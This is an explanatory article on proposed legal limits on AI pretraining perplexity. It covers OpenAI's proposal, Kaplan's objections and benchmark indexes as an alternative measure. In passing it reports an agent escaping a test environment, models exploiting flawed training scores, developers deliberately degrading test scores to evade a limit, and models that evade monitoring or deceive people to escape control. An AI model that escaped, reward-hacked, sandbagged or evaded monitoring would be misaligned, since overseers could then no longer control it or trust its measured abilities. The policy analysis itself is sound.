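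The trigger here is a model's general ability, so nobody has to forecast an attack or a number of victims. Altman and Brockman worry about losing control of AI as well as its misuse. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they warn that even if developers made an AI's goals match their own perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

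For the measure itself, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which depends on how accurately a model can predict the next piece of a text. The company describes it as the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify a figure for that limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty. For now, OpenAI is inviting competitors to take part, and it argues that it needs their agreement because caution puts a company at a disadvantage. It lost ground when it paused training and testing of its best models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

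### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for each of the N tokens in a test text, the evaluator combines the probabilities p:

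perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually appear in a text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 1/512, which is 1/8. The perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A better model with a geometric mean of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers usually publish the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 2.08 for the first model and 1.39 for the second.

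A model's perplexity score depends on the test text. Computer code is repetitive and fairly easy to predict, while a poem is harder, and a model can predict one well and the other poorly. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code because results on one kind may not carry over to the rest. The test text also has to stay out of the training data, or a model could score well by memorising it. A regulator would therefore need a secret text, and would probably have to replace it if it leaked.

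The score also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the word "epidemiology" a total probability of 1/64. The first splits it into two tokens, so its perplexity is the square root of 64, which is 8. The second splits it into three, so its perplexity is the cube root, which is 4. The second looks better even though both predicted the word equally well. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns that changing the vocabulary alone can lower the score.

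Bits per byte solves this second problem. The evaluator adds up the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities, changes the sign, and divides by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, and "epidemiology" has 12 letters of one byte each, so both models score 0.5. The score still depends on the choice of text as much as before.

### The numbers OpenAI released

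Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published the company's scores on held-out code from its own systems. The table converts the values listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) to perplexity.

| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
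| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Between GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 40% to 47%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is a serious problem for setting a legal threshold, because a legislator could choose a score of 0.70 but couldn't say what a model with that score would be able to do.

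Developers could also reach a perplexity limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

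Some of the acceleration may come from the choice of text, since recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov tested this on downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that scores on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell together, so the effect may be minor.

Perplexity has advantages over training compute. It falls when a developer finds a more efficient method, but training compute does not reflect such gains, as Anthropic's disclosure about the Claude models showed. Developers can measure perplexity before the later stages of training, and Kaplan himself calls it an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), it has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

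### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's December 4 response included Anthropic's loss curve, going back to the first Claude model in 2023. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last of them is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A limit that applied only on release would not have covered any of the three.

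Nobody can compare the two companies' curves directly, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan's argument relies mainly on comparisons between models from the same company. He sets their loss against Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these figures from Anthropic:

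| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, which takes place after developers measure the loss. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

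This is Kaplan's first and strongest objection. Ivanov has estimated how much it matters, using 19 downloadable reasoning models and a similar index from the research group Epoch AI. Models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If those rates held under a limit, a gain of 20 points would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. A limit on perplexity would then at most halve the speed of progress (the 95% interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies, which might put far more effort into reinforcement learning if they had no other way to improve.

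His second objection is that a developer could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and it would pass any limit however capable it was.

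An auditor would notice that, but might miss a milder version. If a model gave 1% of the tokens probabilities 22,000 times too low, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.10 (1% of ln 22,000). A model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 would then measure 0.80, even though its predictions for the other 99% of the tokens were unchanged.

A model can also score badly without any trickery. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose one model picks the right token nine times in ten, giving it a probability of 99%, but gives the right token a probability of only 1 in 100,000 when it picks wrongly. Its perplexity is 3.2. A more hesitant model picks the right token seven times in ten, giving it a probability of 50% in those cases and 20% in the rest. Its perplexity is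 2.6, so a limit would stop it first even though it is less accurate.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to reveal any ability its developer has hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once.

Kaplan's third objection is that a rule restricting only pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit flaws in how a practice task is scored. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent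 incidents. Kaplan and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which methods a rule restricts, but the concern doesn't depend on who raises it.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Kaplan publicly by early December, but Pachocki had already conceded part of the case. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties Pachocki named in his own post, including that companies are hard to compare, that some progress happens outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since some of any text is impossible to predict. Pachocki had also proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan was partly attacking a simpler rule than the one OpenAI suggested.

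Larsen and colleagues still think the simple rule would help if a competent third party enforced it. They believe such a body could easily assemble one test text for all developers. They worry more that, while companies waited at the limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them in large models. Capabilities could then jump when the limit rose or a company broke it. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that waited a year could use computing six times as effectively in its next training run. Thieves could also take the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods as well, which would be much harder to police than a score.

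### A benchmark index as the legal measure

An index of benchmark results would address Kaplan's first objection, because evaluators test the finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the best-known one. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, using the single scale that Ho and colleagues developed for models and tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

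Outsiders can run many of these tests on a model the public can use, without needing access to its base version or its token probabilities. Differences in how companies split text into tokens don't matter.

But the index would be awkward to use as a legal limit. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's score could move from 149.8 to 150.1 without anyone changing the model. The estimate for o1-mini is 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, so nobody could be confident which side of a 135 limit it was on. Differences of a few points matter because Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. A law could reduce these problems by freezing one version of the index and requiring a safety margin, but a frozen set of tests would become too easy within a few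 years.

Companies could still game an index. They now want high scores, and Epoch AI warns that some train for particular benchmarks. Under a limit they would want low scores, and Heim and Koessler worry that developers could make a model do worse on a test. An index also gives less warning than loss, which developers can forecast before training.

It also wouldn't help for each company to keep its own version. Anthropic's index adapts Epoch AI's method but relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group, notes that the index's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Alongside loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

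### General capability and the danger of mass casualties

A more capable general model will usually be more useful to someone planning an attack, because it can provide more biological information with fewer mistakes. But the danger also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success alone and a 10% chance with a strong model's help, but the model's safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attackers from getting that help. On average, the chance of success rises by only 0.09 percentage points. A weaker model that anyone can download without safeguards might raise every attacker's chance to 4%. That increase of 3 points is about 33 times as large, even though the weaker model has a lower general score.

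OpenAI's proposal could handle the strong model sensibly, because it lets a developer pass a limit after showing adequate safeguards. Those safeguards would have to include protection against theft. If someone stole the strong model's weights and trained it to stop refusing, it would add 9 points, three times as much as the weaker model. But OpenAI ties its first limit to monitoring AI behaviour, which doesn't establish that a model refuses to help with a weapon. An official would still need direct tests of dangerous ability to establish that.

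General capability is a better guide to loss of control, the danger Altman and Brockman emphasise, because a model would need several abilities at once to escape its developer, such as planning, hacking and deceiving people. Perplexity still suits their aim poorly, because they want a limit relative to people. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token when they were far worse at almost everything else, so no human score could serve as the limit.

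For mass-casualty law, the main weakness of a limit on general capability is that it could miss narrow biological models. A model like Evo 2, trained only on DNA, would score very poorly on a test of computer code and couldn't attempt most benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A DNA model that could design a dangerous virus would therefore appear to be among the least capable models.

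A regulator could instead measure perplexity on data relevant to the dangerous capability. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4, and a model that has learned the patterns in a genome scores lower. Evo 2 should have higher perplexity on the genomes of viruses that its developers left out of the training data. A test on held-out virus genomes could confirm this and show whether someone had later fine-tuned the model on the missing data. It would not show whether a virus the model designed would work, and testing that in a laboratory could itself be dangerous.
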